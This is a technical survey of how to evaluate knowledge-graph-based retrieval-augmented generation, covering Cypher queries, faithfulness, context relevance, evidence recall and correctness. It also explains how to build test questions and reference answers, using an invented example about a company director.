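# Evaluating faithfulness and answer correctness when a language model answers from a knowledge graph

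## How a model answers from a property graph, and the four things to measure

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its points are things such as people, companies or documents, and its lines are the connections between them. A program can fetch the facts relevant to a question and turn them into text, which a language model reads to write the answer. Researchers have built systems like this for the Swiss company register and for the code of a commercial web application.

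The program may fetch facts that are irrelevant to the question. The model may state things that the facts do not support, or answer a question that the user did not ask. Even when the program fetches the relevant facts and the model answers the question from them, the answer can be false because the graph is out of date. Evaluators therefore measure context relevance, faithfulness, answer relevance and correctness separately.

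### Property graphs and Cypher

A property graph, the kind of knowledge graph treated here, represents things as nodes and the connections between them as relationships. Neo4j's *Graph database concepts* explains that a node can have labels that sort it into classes, such as Person or Company. A relationship runs from one node to another and always has a direction and exactly one type. Both nodes and relationships can have properties, which are key-value pairs. Relationship properties matter for evaluation because they often hold dates. For example, the start and end dates of a directorship describe the connection between a person and a company rather than either one alone.

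One small invented example will serve from here on. A user asks: "Which of Nordbau AG's suppliers does Mara Keller direct today?" The system fetches six relationships:

```
(Mara Keller)-[DIRECTS {since: 2019}]->(Alder AG)
(Mara Keller)-[DIRECTS {since: 2021, until: 2023}]->(Birch GmbH)
(Alder AG)-[SUPPLIES]->(Nordbau AG)
(Birch GmbH)-[SUPPLIES]->(Nordbau AG)
(Cedar SA)-[SUPPLIES]->(Nordbau AG)
(Alder AG)-[HAS_SEAT]->(Basel)
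```

Cypher is a query language for property graphs. It began in the Neo4j database, and other products had adopted it by the time Francis, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Semantics of the Language Cypher*, wrote down exactly what its core means. ISO/IEC (2024) has since published an international standard, GQL, for a language of the same kind. A Cypher query describes a pattern, and the database returns every place in the graph where the pattern fits. For the question about Keller the query could be:

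```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Mara Keller'})-[d:DIRECTS]->(c:Company)
      -[:SUPPLIES]->(:Company {name: 'Nordbau AG'})
WHERE d.until IS NULL
RETURN c.name
```

Round brackets stand for nodes and square brackets for relationships. The WHERE line keeps only directorships without an end date. The database returns only Alder AG, because Keller's directorship at Birch GmbH has an end date and nothing connects Keller to Cedar SA.

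The `IS NULL` condition on the end date assumes that a directorship without an end date is current. A property that a relationship lacks reads as null, which according to Neo4j's *Working with null* means a missing or unknown value, not that the directorship is ongoing. A comparison with null also yields null, and WHERE discards every row whose condition is not true, so a query with `d.until >= 2026` runs without an error but returns nothing.

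### Four ways to fetch the facts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches information for a question and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. RAG is used because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends and never included a client's files. *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (Kore and Krishnan, 2026) describes three parts: a knowledge store, a retriever that searches it and a generator, usually a language model. When the information comes from or through a graph, the method is called GraphRAG.

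The most direct way to retrieve is to have a model translate the question into Cypher. This works better than it used to, but it still fails in ways that are hard to see. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CypherBench, a test set of 2,348 questions over seven graphs, where a query counts as right if it returns the same result as the reference query. A small model got 31.4% right and a strong one 71.76%. The paper's own system, which checks draft queries against the schema and the stored data and repairs them, reached 88.50%. One example question is how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The graph stores each relation twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction runs without error but counts every partner twice.

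Another approach starts from nodes that match the question and collects relevant nodes around them. In the version that *LiteRAG* (2026) describes, the program searches outward from all the matched nodes at once, computes how relevant each neighbour is to the question, and keeps those that are relevant enough. The walk ends when no neighbour qualifies, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps or of nodes per starting point. A walk like this from Mara Keller and Nordbau AG could produce the six relationships above. It would include Basel because Basel is connected to Alder AG.

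Tang and colleagues call a system an agent if the model chooses during the run whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often, and a pipeline if the designer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) give the model four tools, which let it find a node by a property, list a node's neighbours, list the distinct values of a property, and write itself a note. Every tool except the note amounts to a fixed Cypher query, and the model may take up to 30 turns. They object to generating one query for the whole question, arguing that a model rarely recovers from a faulty query when the path to the answer is unknown. Chen and colleagues' repaired queries weaken that objection, at least for questions like those in CypherBench.

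*CODENS* (Kelious, Tahri and Bardet, 2026) offers several of these methods on a single Neo4j graph of program code. A user can have the system match nodes only, walk one or two hops out from the matches, or use an agent. The walk follows every type of relationship. The agent can choose which types to follow and write its own Cypher, but this can take many steps (between 4 and 24 on 11 test questions).

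Microsoft's GraphRAG, described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), answers questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. A few facts aren't enough to answer such a question. The system uses a model to extract entities and relationships from the documents, then divides the resulting graph into nested communities of closely connected nodes. The model writes a summary of each community in advance. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from batches of summaries, rates each draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100, discards those rated 0 and merges the rest. This method is poorly suited to looking up a single fact, such as whom Keller directs. It also changes what an evaluator can check, because the model answers from summaries written by an earlier model call, not from the relationships themselves. Edge and colleagues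 considered faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance unsuited to questions about a whole collection, and instead had a model compare rival answers in pairs.

### From the world to the answer

Retrieval is one step in a longer chain:

world → source documents → graph → retrieved subgraph → context → answer

Suppose Mara Keller becomes director of Alder AG. A document, such as a notice in an official gazette, reports the appointment, and a person or a program enters the report in the graph. For a given question, the retriever selects part of the graph, called the retrieved subgraph. Serialisation turns this subgraph into text, which is the context the model reads before it writes its answer. Facts can drop out or change at every step.

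Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, measured part of the information loss between documents and graph. They turned seven years of the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, about seven million records, into a Neo4j graph with over five million nodes. They loaded structured fields directly and used a language model to extract the many people and companies that appear only in the notices' free text. To limit the cost, they ran the model on 541,345 of some 2.18 million events and cut each text off at 2,000 characters. In 120 notices they reviewed by hand, the model had found 95.6% of the people, 65.1% of the companies that the structured fields did not already cover, and 48.2% of the links between an actor and its role. Because of these gaps, a question about which liquidator handled a bankruptcy may get a wrong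 answer even if the retriever and the answering model work perfectly.

Serialisation also loses information. Suppose the program writes each relationship as a sentence without its properties, so the context reads "Mara Keller directs Alder AG. Mara Keller directs Birch GmbH." A model that answers "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" has followed its context exactly. The end date was in the graph and in the retrieved subgraph, but the program left it out of the context.

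In the example, the serialisation keeps the dates, but the graph already contains an error. Mara Keller left Alder AG in 2024, and the graph does not record her departure, perhaps because nobody filed a notice or because the import missed it. The six relationships are otherwise correct.

### What each measure compares

**Context relevance** compares the context with the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines a context as relevant to the extent that it holds only what the question needs. If the question is about who directs what, including Alder AG's seat in Basel lowers the score. Irrelevant text costs money, and models use long contexts less well, especially the material in the middle. A context with no irrelevant text can still lack a fact that the answer depends on, so a separate measure, evidence recall, gives the share of the needed evidence that the retriever found.

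**Faithfulness** measures whether the answer's claims follow from the context. A claim is a single statement that can be checked on its own. As a reply to the question, "Alder AG" contains three claims: that Keller directs Alder AG, that she does so today, and that Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG. The context supports all three if a missing end date means the post continues, which is the convention this example uses. An evaluator who rejects that convention would have to mark "today" as unsupported, so it is better to settle this before scoring starts.

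**Answer relevance** measures how well the answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. "Cedar SA" is relevant even though it is false. "Alder AG has its seat in Basel" is true and follows from the context, but it tells the user nothing about Keller. Es and colleagues also penalize answers that are incomplete or contain redundant material. In the *CODENS* evaluation, all 11 answers had a perfect automatic faithfulness score, but one of them received a human rating of 3 out of 5 for both relevance and completeness, with the comment that it was vague, long and incomplete.

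**Correctness** compares the answer with a reference answer that the evaluator takes to be true.

In 2023, Es and colleagues grouped context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance into a set of measures and used a language model to score each one. They designed the set to work without reference answers because people who build these systems usually don't have them. They presented it as a set of proxies for correctness, together with a check on whether the retrieved passages are useful.

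Even when reference answers are available, scoring correctness alone doesn't show why an answer is wrong. Tang and colleagues point out that the retriever may never have found the evidence, or the model may have had it and ignored it, and that the two faults need different repairs. The proxies alone aren't enough either, because a faithful answer can be false.

### Faithful, true, and correct by which standard

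Here are four possible answers to the question about Keller:

| Answer | Faithful to the context? | True in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder AG" | yes | no |
| "None" | no | yes |
| "Not Birch GmbH, which she left in 2023" | yes | yes |
| "Birch GmbH" | no | no |

The system should answer "Alder AG" given this graph, but that answer is false. No faithfulness check can catch the error, because it compares the answer only with the context. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents such a checker and lists as a limitation that, if the context is wrong or incomplete, the checker may pass false statements that agree with the context and flag true ones as baseless.

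"None" contradicts the context but happens to be right. The model's training data may have included a report of Keller's departure, or the model may have been lucky. The faulty query with `d.until >= 2026` returns an empty table, which may well lead a model to answer "none", so that two errors produce a correct answer. The answer is still unfaithful to the six relationships, although an evaluator who looked only at the empty table could miss that.

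Unfaithful statements can still be true, but in 2020 they seldom were. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined machine-written news summaries and found that over 90% of the material the models had added, beyond what the article supported, was wrong. Models have learned a great deal since, so that share may now be lower. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports on a contest in answering scientific questions, where GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores and had the highest answer relevance, 0.756. Its faithfulness to the passages it cited was only 0.417, against 0.758 for the team's own pipeline, which corrected its answers against the sources and sometimes declined to answer. The stronger models had answered mainly from memory when the contexts were noisy. A model can recall less about a private graph, so the 2020 figure may be the better guide there,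 but a public company register is partly on the web, so a model may recall some of its contents.

The remark about Birch GmbH is faithful and true, but it would score badly on correctness because it does not name a supplier or rule out the others. The response "the records do not settle this" would also score badly if the graph contains an answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company documents, lists this as one way for a response to be faithful but incorrect. Correctness therefore requires both truth in the table's sense and the answer that the question called for.

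The evaluator also has to choose whether to take the reference answer from the graph or from the world. "Alder AG" is correct according to the graph, but the correct answer in the world is "none". The graph standard is precise. Francis and colleagues define a query's output as a function of only the query and the stored graph, output(Q, G), so anyone who runs the query above on the same graph gets the same name.

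Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, supply terms for the gap between the two. They compare a real knowledge base, K, with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement about its domain. K is correct if everything in it is also in Kⁱ, and complete for some selection of facts if K and Kⁱ give the same result for that selection. By this definition the example graph is arguably correct, since Keller did take up her post at Alder AG in 2019, but it is incomplete because an end date is missing. The false answer comes from how one interprets the missing date. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not in the graph is false, so Keller never left. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown whether she left, because the graph gives only her start date. Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world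 assumption reasonable in limited domains, such as a corporate database that lists every employee. A company register looks like such a domain, yet the assumption still gives a false answer in the example.

An answer can also be judged against the source documents, rather than against the graph or the world. Capozzi and Helbing used two sets of questions with reference answers. They generated 300 questions from the graph itself and state that this set tests whether the agent can recover what the graph contains, not the quality of the graph. They wrote another 60 by hand and checked each reference answer against the registry fields and the original notices. Suppose the gazette announced Keller's departure but the import missed it. The first method would give "Alder AG" as the reference answer, and the second would give "none". If nobody filed the notice, both methods would give "Alder AG",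 and finding the error would require checking with the company itself.

Which standard to use depends on who needs the score. A developer who wants to know whether the retriever and the model work should score against the graph, since neither causes a stale record. A bank that is about to lend to Alder AG because of who its director is needs answers scored against the real world, or against the closest approximation it can check. Anyone who publishes a correctness score should therefore name the standard and, if it is the graph, the date up to which the graph was current.

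## Building test questions and reference answers

An evaluator needs test questions and, to score correctness, a reference answer for each. Researchers often take both from public question sets so that others can compare results. A company with a private graph has to build its own set, because public sets don't include questions about its data, such as who its suppliers are. In both cases, a wrong reference answer distorts the scores, because a system loses points for answering correctly and gains them for repeating the error.

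### Errors in public question sets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 public datasets and found that on average only 57% were correct. Two annotators reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. The rate was lower for the two most widely used datasets, at 52% for WebQSP, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions, and 49.3% for ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), whose questions are harder versions of WebQSP's. About 30 papers on graph-based RAG between 2023 and 2025 tested systems on one or both. For most of the other datasets the annotators saw only 60 pairs, so sampling error alone could shift a single dataset's rate by about 13 points either way, which is too little to explain such a low average.

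Some reference answers are wrong. WebQSP's answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is "2005". Others are outdated. One gives Ollanta Humala as the answer to who is president of Peru "now", although his term ended in 2016. Others are incomplete. For a question about the heraldic supporters on the British coat of arms, the GraphQuestions dataset lists the lion but not the unicorn.

Whether an outdated answer counts as wrong depends on the standard used. Zhang and colleagues judged the answers against the facts at the time of their audit. But WebQSP and CWQ use Freebase, a public graph that nobody has maintained since 2016, and Humala may well be correct according to Freebase. Measured against the graph, the rates of correct answers would be somewhat higher, though "2005" would be wrong by either standard.

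The questions can be faulty too. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes or two fictional characters. In another set, FreebaseQA, 98.7% of the sampled question-answer pairs were correct, but GPT-4o answered about 90% of the questions without a graph, so a high score on FreebaseQA is little evidence of good retrieval.

### From a pattern in the graph to a question

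An evaluator can avoid many of these errors by generating questions from the graph, because the database then computes the answer. Suppose that the six relationships around Mara Keller are the whole graph. The evaluator first samples a pattern, for example a person who directs a company that supplies another company, and runs a query for every place where it fits:

```
MATCH (p:Person)-[d:DIRECTS]->(c:Company)-[:SUPPLIES]->(b:Company)
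WHERE d.until IS NULL
RETURN p.name, b.name, collect(c.name) AS answer
```

The database returns one row containing Mara Keller, Nordbau AG and the answer list [Alder AG]. A language model uses this row and the pattern to write the question "Which of Nordbau AG's suppliers does Mara Keller direct today?" The evaluator stores the question, the query with the two names filled in, the answer, and the two relationships that lead to it (Keller directs Alder AG, and Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG). The evaluator will need these relationships later to measure evidence recall.

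The last step is to check the question, query and answer against one another. Suppose the model had written "Which of Nordbau AG's suppliers has Mara Keller directed?" The question is fluent and the query runs, but the reference answer would be incomplete because it omits Birch GmbH, which Keller directed until 2023. Running the query can't reveal this mismatch, so a person or a second model has to compare the question's wording with the query's conditions.

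*PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) automates the procedure for property graphs. Its program starts from question templates with gaps and runs queries to find names and values that produce at least one result. It then checks that each candidate query only reads data, uses labels and properties that exist in the graph, follows relationships in their stored direction, and returns at least one row. A language model then judges whether the question is clear and means the same as the query. With a small local model, the program accepted 3,000 of 4,925 candidates on two public test graphs, one of financial transactions and one of a social network. It rejected most of the others as duplicates or because the query returned nothing.

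To test the judging model, one person labelled 80 candidates. The model had accepted none that the person considered bad, but it had rejected about 29% of those the person considered good. This is the better kind of error for a test set, because losing a good question does less harm than keeping a wrong reference answer. However, Ranganath and Raghavendra warn that a query that runs isn't necessarily correct, and 80 labels from one person can't rule out occasional false acceptances. The questions are also less varied than their number suggests. In a random selection, the number of distinct query shapes was only about 6% of the number of questions. A selection method that favoured novelty raised this to 13.5%. A system can therefore earn many points by handling one common shape well.

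### Letting a model choose the pattern

Templates limit what a set can ask. In KGQAGen, the pipeline that Zhang and colleagues built after their audit, a language model decides what to ask about. It works on Wikidata, a large public graph that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object and uses the query language SPARQL instead of Cypher. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The program picks a starting entity from a list of important Wikipedia articles and fetches about 15 of its neighbours.
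2. GPT-4.1 judges whether this subgraph can support a specific question that needs at least two steps of reasoning. If it can't, the model names entities to explore, the program adds some of their neighbours, and the model judges again.
3. Once the subgraph suffices, the model writes the question, the answer, the smallest set of facts that supports it, and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the result differs from the model's answer, a smaller model revises the query up to three times, and the program discards the item if no revision works.

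This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 remained after the last step. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 of the remaining questions using the same protocol as in their audit and judged 289 (96.3%) correct.

The 11 faulty items show the kinds of error that running a query can miss. In six, the model invented a relationship or misdescribed an entity. One of these six asks for an artist, but its reference answer is the title of the painting. Two other questions contain their own answers, and one has a reference that omits valid answers. The remaining two inherited errors from Wikidata. For example, Wikidata records a company's product as "flow measurement", which is a task. Zhang and colleagues explain that their check only required the query's result to overlap with the proposed answer, although elsewhere they describe the pipeline as requiring the two to be equal. An overlap check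 can pass an answer list that includes a wrong name or omits a correct one.

*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) reports further problems in the KGQAGen questions. The answer appears word for word in 9.4% of the test questions. In 70.8%, the program's starting entity is itself an answer, and Zhang and colleagues gave that entity to the systems they tested as the place to start searching. Such questions are poor tests even when their reference answers are correct. Cattaneo and colleagues have a competing question set, but the KGQAGen data is public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

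GTSQA has 32,099 questions over Wikidata, each with the subgraph needed to answer it. A model receives a sampled subgraph and writes a question, an answer, a query, and a list of the entities named in the question and the facts used. A program discards the item if the query's result does not include the model's answer, or if the listed facts and entities are not used in the query. Only 10–25% of candidates pass these checks. A different model then rewords the question to make it sound more natural.

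The reference answer comes from running the query on all of Wikidata, because a model that sees only a small subgraph can miss answers elsewhere. For example, one question was who directed the Italian film, originally in French, based on a certain novel by Dumas. The model's answer was Fernando Cerchio, but the query also returned Henri Decoin, who directed another film that fits the description.

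Cattaneo and colleagues also check whether a question needs every entity it names by rerunning the query without some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. The question about Keller fails this check. In the six relationships, Alder AG is the only company she directs today, so "Which company does Mara Keller direct today?" has the same answer. A system could ignore the suppliers and still answer correctly. If Keller also directed a company that did not supply Nordbau AG, the question would test both conditions. About a quarter of GTSQA's training questions have such a shortcut, but none of its 1,622 test questions do.

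Three people who had no part in the project audited 150 of GTSQA's test questions, with two of them rating each question. Both raters found the wording acceptable in 92.0% of cases, the meaning clear enough in 92.7%, and the match between question and query at least mostly right in 92.0%. Both gave the match the top rating in only 73.3%. The sample deliberately included many questions with rare and complicated shapes, so these rates don't estimate the quality of the whole set. The raters did not check whether the answers were true, so the figures are not comparable with KGQAGen's 96%. GTSQA depends on Wikidata for the truth of its answers. The questions started from a graph extracted in 2015, and the program removed those that relied on facts no longer present in a July 2025 snapshot.

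### Questions from summaries and questions from the graph

When a graph has been extracted from documents, the evaluator can also generate questions from the documents. Some developers of GraphRAG systems join the beginnings and ends of the documents into a summary of the whole collection and ask a model what users might want to know. Zeng, Luo and colleagues tried this on the first Harry Potter novel in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025). One of the generated questions was about which quantitative methods can predict box office success, and the novel can't answer it.

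Their alternative builds each question from a sampled node, an edge (one relationship between two nodes) or a larger subgraph, which the program collects by a random walk. The model that writes the question receives the sampled facts and the passages the program extracted them from, or, for a subgraph, a summary of those passages.

Zeng and colleagues generated 150 summary-based questions and 150 graph-based ones. The graph-based questions mentioned 64 different entities from the novel, while the summary-based ones mentioned only 11, mostly minor characters from its opening, such as Mr Dursley. Forty participants each rated 15 questions of each kind on a five-point scale. The average rating for answerability, meaning whether the text alone is enough to answer the question, was 4.40 for the graph-based questions and 2.92 for the summary-based ones. The graph-based questions also scored higher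 for comprehensibility (4.45 against 3.56) and specificity (4.40 against 3.40).

The difference in answerability is large, but the study covers one novel, and the participants rated the questions from a general knowledge of the story and a plot summary, without having to find the answers. Evaluators also don't always want specific questions, although the box office question would be useless for any system. A set made only of questions about single nodes and edges would not test Microsoft's GraphRAG on the broad questions it is meant for.

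### What questions from the graph cannot reveal

The graph does not record that Keller left Alder AG, so the procedure above produces a false reference answer. The query returns "Alder AG", the model phrases a clear question, and every check passes. A system then gets full marks for answering "Alder AG" and none for the true answer, "none". More questions of this kind would not fix this, because the reference answers and the system's evidence come from the same records.

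Missing facts are even harder to notice than wrong ones. If the import misses a company, no sampled pattern contains it and no test question covers it. Zeng and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the model the original passages so it can correct a badly extracted fact, but the graph still determines which passages it gets.

Capozzi and Helbing's study of the Swiss company register uses 300 graph-based questions, divided equally among direct lookups, questions that follow several relationships, and questions about sequences of events or totals. Fixed Cypher queries extracted subgraphs, and GPT-5 turned each one into a question and a reference answer. Capozzi and Helbing then compared 60 of these items with the original notices and found every answer at least partly supported. The text of a notice directly supported 14 of the answers. The other 46 required combining the text with other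 evidence, such as structured registry fields, connected events, the order of events, or links between different spellings of a name.

This result makes invented answers unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against missing ones, because the checkers retrieved the notices from the graph database itself. If the graph contains only half of the bankruptcies in which a certain person acted as liquidator, the reference list for a question about them will be incomplete even though a notice supports every entry. The risk is real in this graph, since the extraction step missed about half of the links between actors and their roles in the hand-checked sample.

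*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) criticises benchmarks for scoring only the final output and treating graph construction as a black box. It evaluates the graph's quality as a separate stage. Test questions can also expose errors in the graph, but only if some of them come from outside it.

### Adding questions checked against the sources

The 60 questions that Capozzi and Helbing wrote by hand are a good example of how to write test questions and reference answers. For each question, they located the relevant companies, people and notices, worked out which names referred to the same person or company, followed changes of legal status, and then checked the answer against the sources. This is slow, so there are only 60 of these questions, compared with 300 of the others.

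To look for gaps in the graph, it is best to draw documents at random from the full archive, including those the import skipped, and to write the question and answer before consulting the graph. A single document isn't enough, because a 2019 notice announcing Keller's appointment would give "Alder AG" as the answer, just as the graph does. The person writing the reference answer also has to search for later notices about the same people and companies and, if the question asks for a list, for notices that might add to it.

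The evaluator can then also run the query and store both the graph answer and the source answer, each with its date. The share of questions on which the two differ estimates how often a system that works perfectly would still answer incorrectly because of the graph. Storing the query also makes the graph answer easy to update. Once someone enters the missing end date of Keller's directorship at Alder AG, rerunning the query changes the graph answer to "none". Updating the source answer requires a new search of the sources, because a query on the graph can't find a notice that was never entered there.

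### Adding questions without an answer

Users also ask about things that the graph does not contain. A system should then say that it doesn't know, but many don't. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports that when the correct answer was missing from the retrieved subgraph, the model declined to answer in only 35–57% of cases, depending on the question set. A test set in which every question has an answer can't measure whether a system declines when it should. PIPE-Cypher requires each query to return at least one row, which excludes unanswerable questions. It also excludes questions whose true answer is an empty list, such as the one about Keller once the graph is corrected.

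An empty result can mean "none" or "unknown", and the evaluator has to decide which for each type of relationship. Suppose the evaluator treats the directorships in the example as complete but not the company seats. The six relationships then give these reference answers:

| Question | Reference answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Alder AG have its seat? | Basel | The graph contains the fact. |
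| Does Mara Keller direct Cedar SA? | No | The directorships count as complete. |
| Where does Cedar SA have its seat? | Unknown | The company is in the graph but its seat is not. |
| Where does Dorn KG have its seat? | Unknown | The company is not in the graph. |

The last two rows match a distinction in *PassiveQA* (2026), a system that gives users one explanation when the topic is absent from its knowledge base and another when the topic is present but the needed information is missing. A test set should contain both kinds of question. The question about Cedar SA is probably harder, because a search returns real facts about the company and the model may fill the gap, for instance by taking Basel from Alder AG.

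Deleting facts from a copy of the graph is one way to produce such questions. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses versions of WebQSP and CWQ in which a program has randomly deleted facts needed for the answers, at levels of 20% and 40%. These versions are easy to make, but they start from the question sets in which Zhang and colleagues found about half of the sampled pairs faulty.

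*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies a more controlled form of deletion to linguistic puzzles. It removes a single example to make a puzzle unsolvable, so each unsolvable puzzle has a solvable twin that differs only in that example. Removing one relationship from a graph can produce the same kind of pair. The answer to the first question in the table is "Basel" when the graph contains the relationship between Alder AG and Basel, and "unknown" when that relationship is removed. A system that always declines or always guesses "Basel" gets only one of the two right, so a system must respond to the evidence to get both.

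The evaluator must recompute the reference answer after each deletion, because a deletion does not always make a question unanswerable. Assuming the graph's list of directorships is treated as complete, deleting Keller's directorship at Alder AG changes the answer to the original question from "Alder AG" to "none". If the program instead deletes the end date of her directorship at Birch GmbH, the answer becomes "Alder AG and Birch GmbH". In a larger graph, a second path may still lead to the deleted fact.

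Recording which fact was deleted also helps, because an average over random deletions would mix different effects. *MissDiag* (2026) compared several kinds of system on incomplete graphs and found that removing evidence next to the answer lowered scores most consistently, while removing context around the starting point sometimes made no difference or even raised scores.

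## Measuring whether the retrieved subgraph is relevant and sufficient

Context relevance falls when a retriever returns facts that the question does not need, and evidence recall falls when it omits facts that the answer depends on. Both scores depend on whether the evaluator counts sentences, relationships, nodes or claims, and on which facts the evaluator regards as needed.

### Counting sentences

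Ragas counts sentences. Es and colleagues give a language model the question and the context and ask it to copy out, unchanged, the sentences that could help to answer the question. The score is the share of sentences that the model copies:

```
context relevance = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context
```

If the model finds no useful sentence, or judges the question unanswerable from the context, it outputs "Insufficient Information", which amounts to a score of 0.

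The prompt is looser than the definition of context relevance, because it covers anything that could help, even if it isn't needed. "Birch GmbH supplies Nordbau AG" could help with the question about Mara Keller, because Birch GmbH is a candidate until one sees that she has left the company. Whether a model extracts that sentence depends on how broadly it interprets the prompt.

To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events and used a model to write a question for each. They paired each page's introduction with a longer version containing added sentences that were related but less useful, mostly from pages that link to the original page. Human annotators preferred the higher-scoring version in 70% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This was the lowest agreement of the three measures tested, although the two annotators agreed with each other about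 95% of the time. GPT-3.5, the model they used, often failed to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts, but current models probably do much better.

A better model would not solve the problem that a graph has no sentences until a program writes them. Suppose the program turns each of the six relationships around Keller into one sentence. Two of the six sentences lead to "Alder AG", so the score is 0.33. Another program might write the same subgraph like this:

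> Mara Keller has directed Alder AG since 2019 and directed Birch GmbH from 2021 to 2023. Alder AG, Birch GmbH and Cedar SA supply Nordbau AG. Alder AG has its seat in Basel.

Now two of three sentences are necessary, so the score is 0.67, even though the retriever has done nothing differently. If the program writes the subgraph as a table or in arrow notation, there are no sentences to count.

### Counting relationships

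It is better to count relationships, and to do so before serialisation. The evaluator needs a list of the relationships that lead to the answer, which a question generated from the graph already comes with. The two scores are then the precision and recall used throughout information retrieval:

```
precision = needed relationships retrieved / all relationships retrieved
recall    = needed relationships retrieved / all needed relationships
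```

Precision is the share of retrieved relationships that are needed, which is context relevance counted in relationships. Recall is the share of needed relationships that were retrieved, which is evidence recall. For the question about Keller, the needed relationships are her directorship at Alder AG and Alder AG's supply relationship with Nordbau AG. The retriever found both, along with four others, so precision is 2/6 = 0.33 and recall is 2/2 = 1. A program can compute both scores without a judge and will get the same result every time.

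When questions need several facts, average recall does not show how often the retrieved context is sufficient. Suppose each question needs two relationships. A retriever that finds both for half of the questions and neither for the rest has an average recall of 0.5, and so does one that finds exactly one for every question. The first retrieves enough to answer half of the questions. The second never retrieves enough, because knowing that Keller directs Alder AG, for example, does not show that Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of questions for which recall is 1, since only their contexts are sufficient.

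### Deciding what counts as evidence

Two relationships are enough to derive "Alder AG", but not to establish that it is the whole answer, since Keller might also direct another supplier. Ruling out Birch GmbH requires a third relationship, the directorship that ended in 2023. If the evaluator counts that relationship as evidence, precision for the same six retrieved relationships rises from 0.33 to 0.5. A retriever that returned only the first two relationships would have a recall of 1 if only those two count as evidence, and 0.67 if all three do.

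Cedar SA is harder to handle because no relationship in the graph records that Keller does not direct it. The evaluator can only assume that the graph's list of directorships is complete and check that the retriever fetched all of Keller's.

Why-provenance, a concept from database research, offers a systematic way to draw up the narrow list. The why-provenance of a row in a query's result consists of the sets of stored items, each of which is enough to produce that row. For "Alder AG" there is one such set, containing the two relationships and the nodes they connect. Ganepola, Jakubowski and Hose (2026) compute why-provenance with the ordinary query functions of existing graph databases and report moderate overhead in *Computing Why-Provenance for Property Graph Queries*. Why-provenance covers only rows that appear in the result, so it does not include the end date that excludes Birch GmbH.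 An evaluator who wants to test whether a system can justify leaving a company out has to add such evidence separately.

In a larger graph, a row may have several sufficient sets, for instance when two different paths lead to the same company. A retriever needs only one of them, so recall should use the set it covered best. Combining all the sets into one list would penalise the retriever for ignoring a redundant path. Questions that ask for a total, however, need every relationship they count. For "How many companies supply Nordbau AG?", a retriever that finds two of the three supply relationships has a recall of 0.67 but will lead the model to a wrong number.

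### Counting claims

GraphRAG-Bench, the benchmark that *When to use Graphs in RAG* introduces, calculates evidence recall from claims. With C for the retrieved pieces of context, Q for the question, E for the evidence and K for the claims in the reference, the definitions are:

```
context relevance = (1/|C|) · Σ relevant(c, Q, E)    for each piece c in C
evidence recall   = (1/|K|) · Σ supported(k, C)      for each claim k in K
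```

Each function in the sums returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formulas come from the appendix of *When to use Graphs in RAG*. The main text instead describes context relevance as the semantic similarity between the question and the context, which is a different quantity. For example, "Cedar SA supplies Nordbau AG" is close in meaning to the question about Keller but doesn't help answer it. Comparing a new system with the published scores requires knowing which version the benchmark's code computes.

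Measuring recall in claims rather than relationships also reveals information lost during serialisation. Under the wide definition of evidence, the reference contains three claims: Keller directs Alder AG, Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG, and Keller left Birch GmbH in 2023. Suppose the program drops all dates when it writes the context. Recall counted in relationships is still 3/3, because the retriever fetched all three. Recall counted in claims is 2/3, because nothing in the context supports the claim about her departure. A developer who computes both can trace the loss to serialisation rather than retrieval. However, a model usually has to decide whether the context supports each claim, and it can be wrong.

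Evidence recall and context relevance can differ widely, so neither can replace the other. On summarization questions about novels, the version of Microsoft's GraphRAG that uses community summaries scored 89.7% on evidence recall and 15.4% on context relevance.

### Scoring a generated query

When a model writes a Cypher query, the evaluator can compare it with the reference query. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the two queries return the same result. *CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024) treats two result tables as the same if reordering the rows and columns of one produces the other. A query that fails to run counts as wrong.

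Execution accuracy gives no credit for a query that is nearly right, so Feng and colleagues added a second measure, provenance subgraph Jaccard similarity. It compares the part of the graph that each query matches. If G is the subgraph for the reference query and Ĝ the subgraph for the generated one, the score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of everything in either:

```
similarity = |G ∩ Ĝ| / |G ∪ Ĝ|
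```

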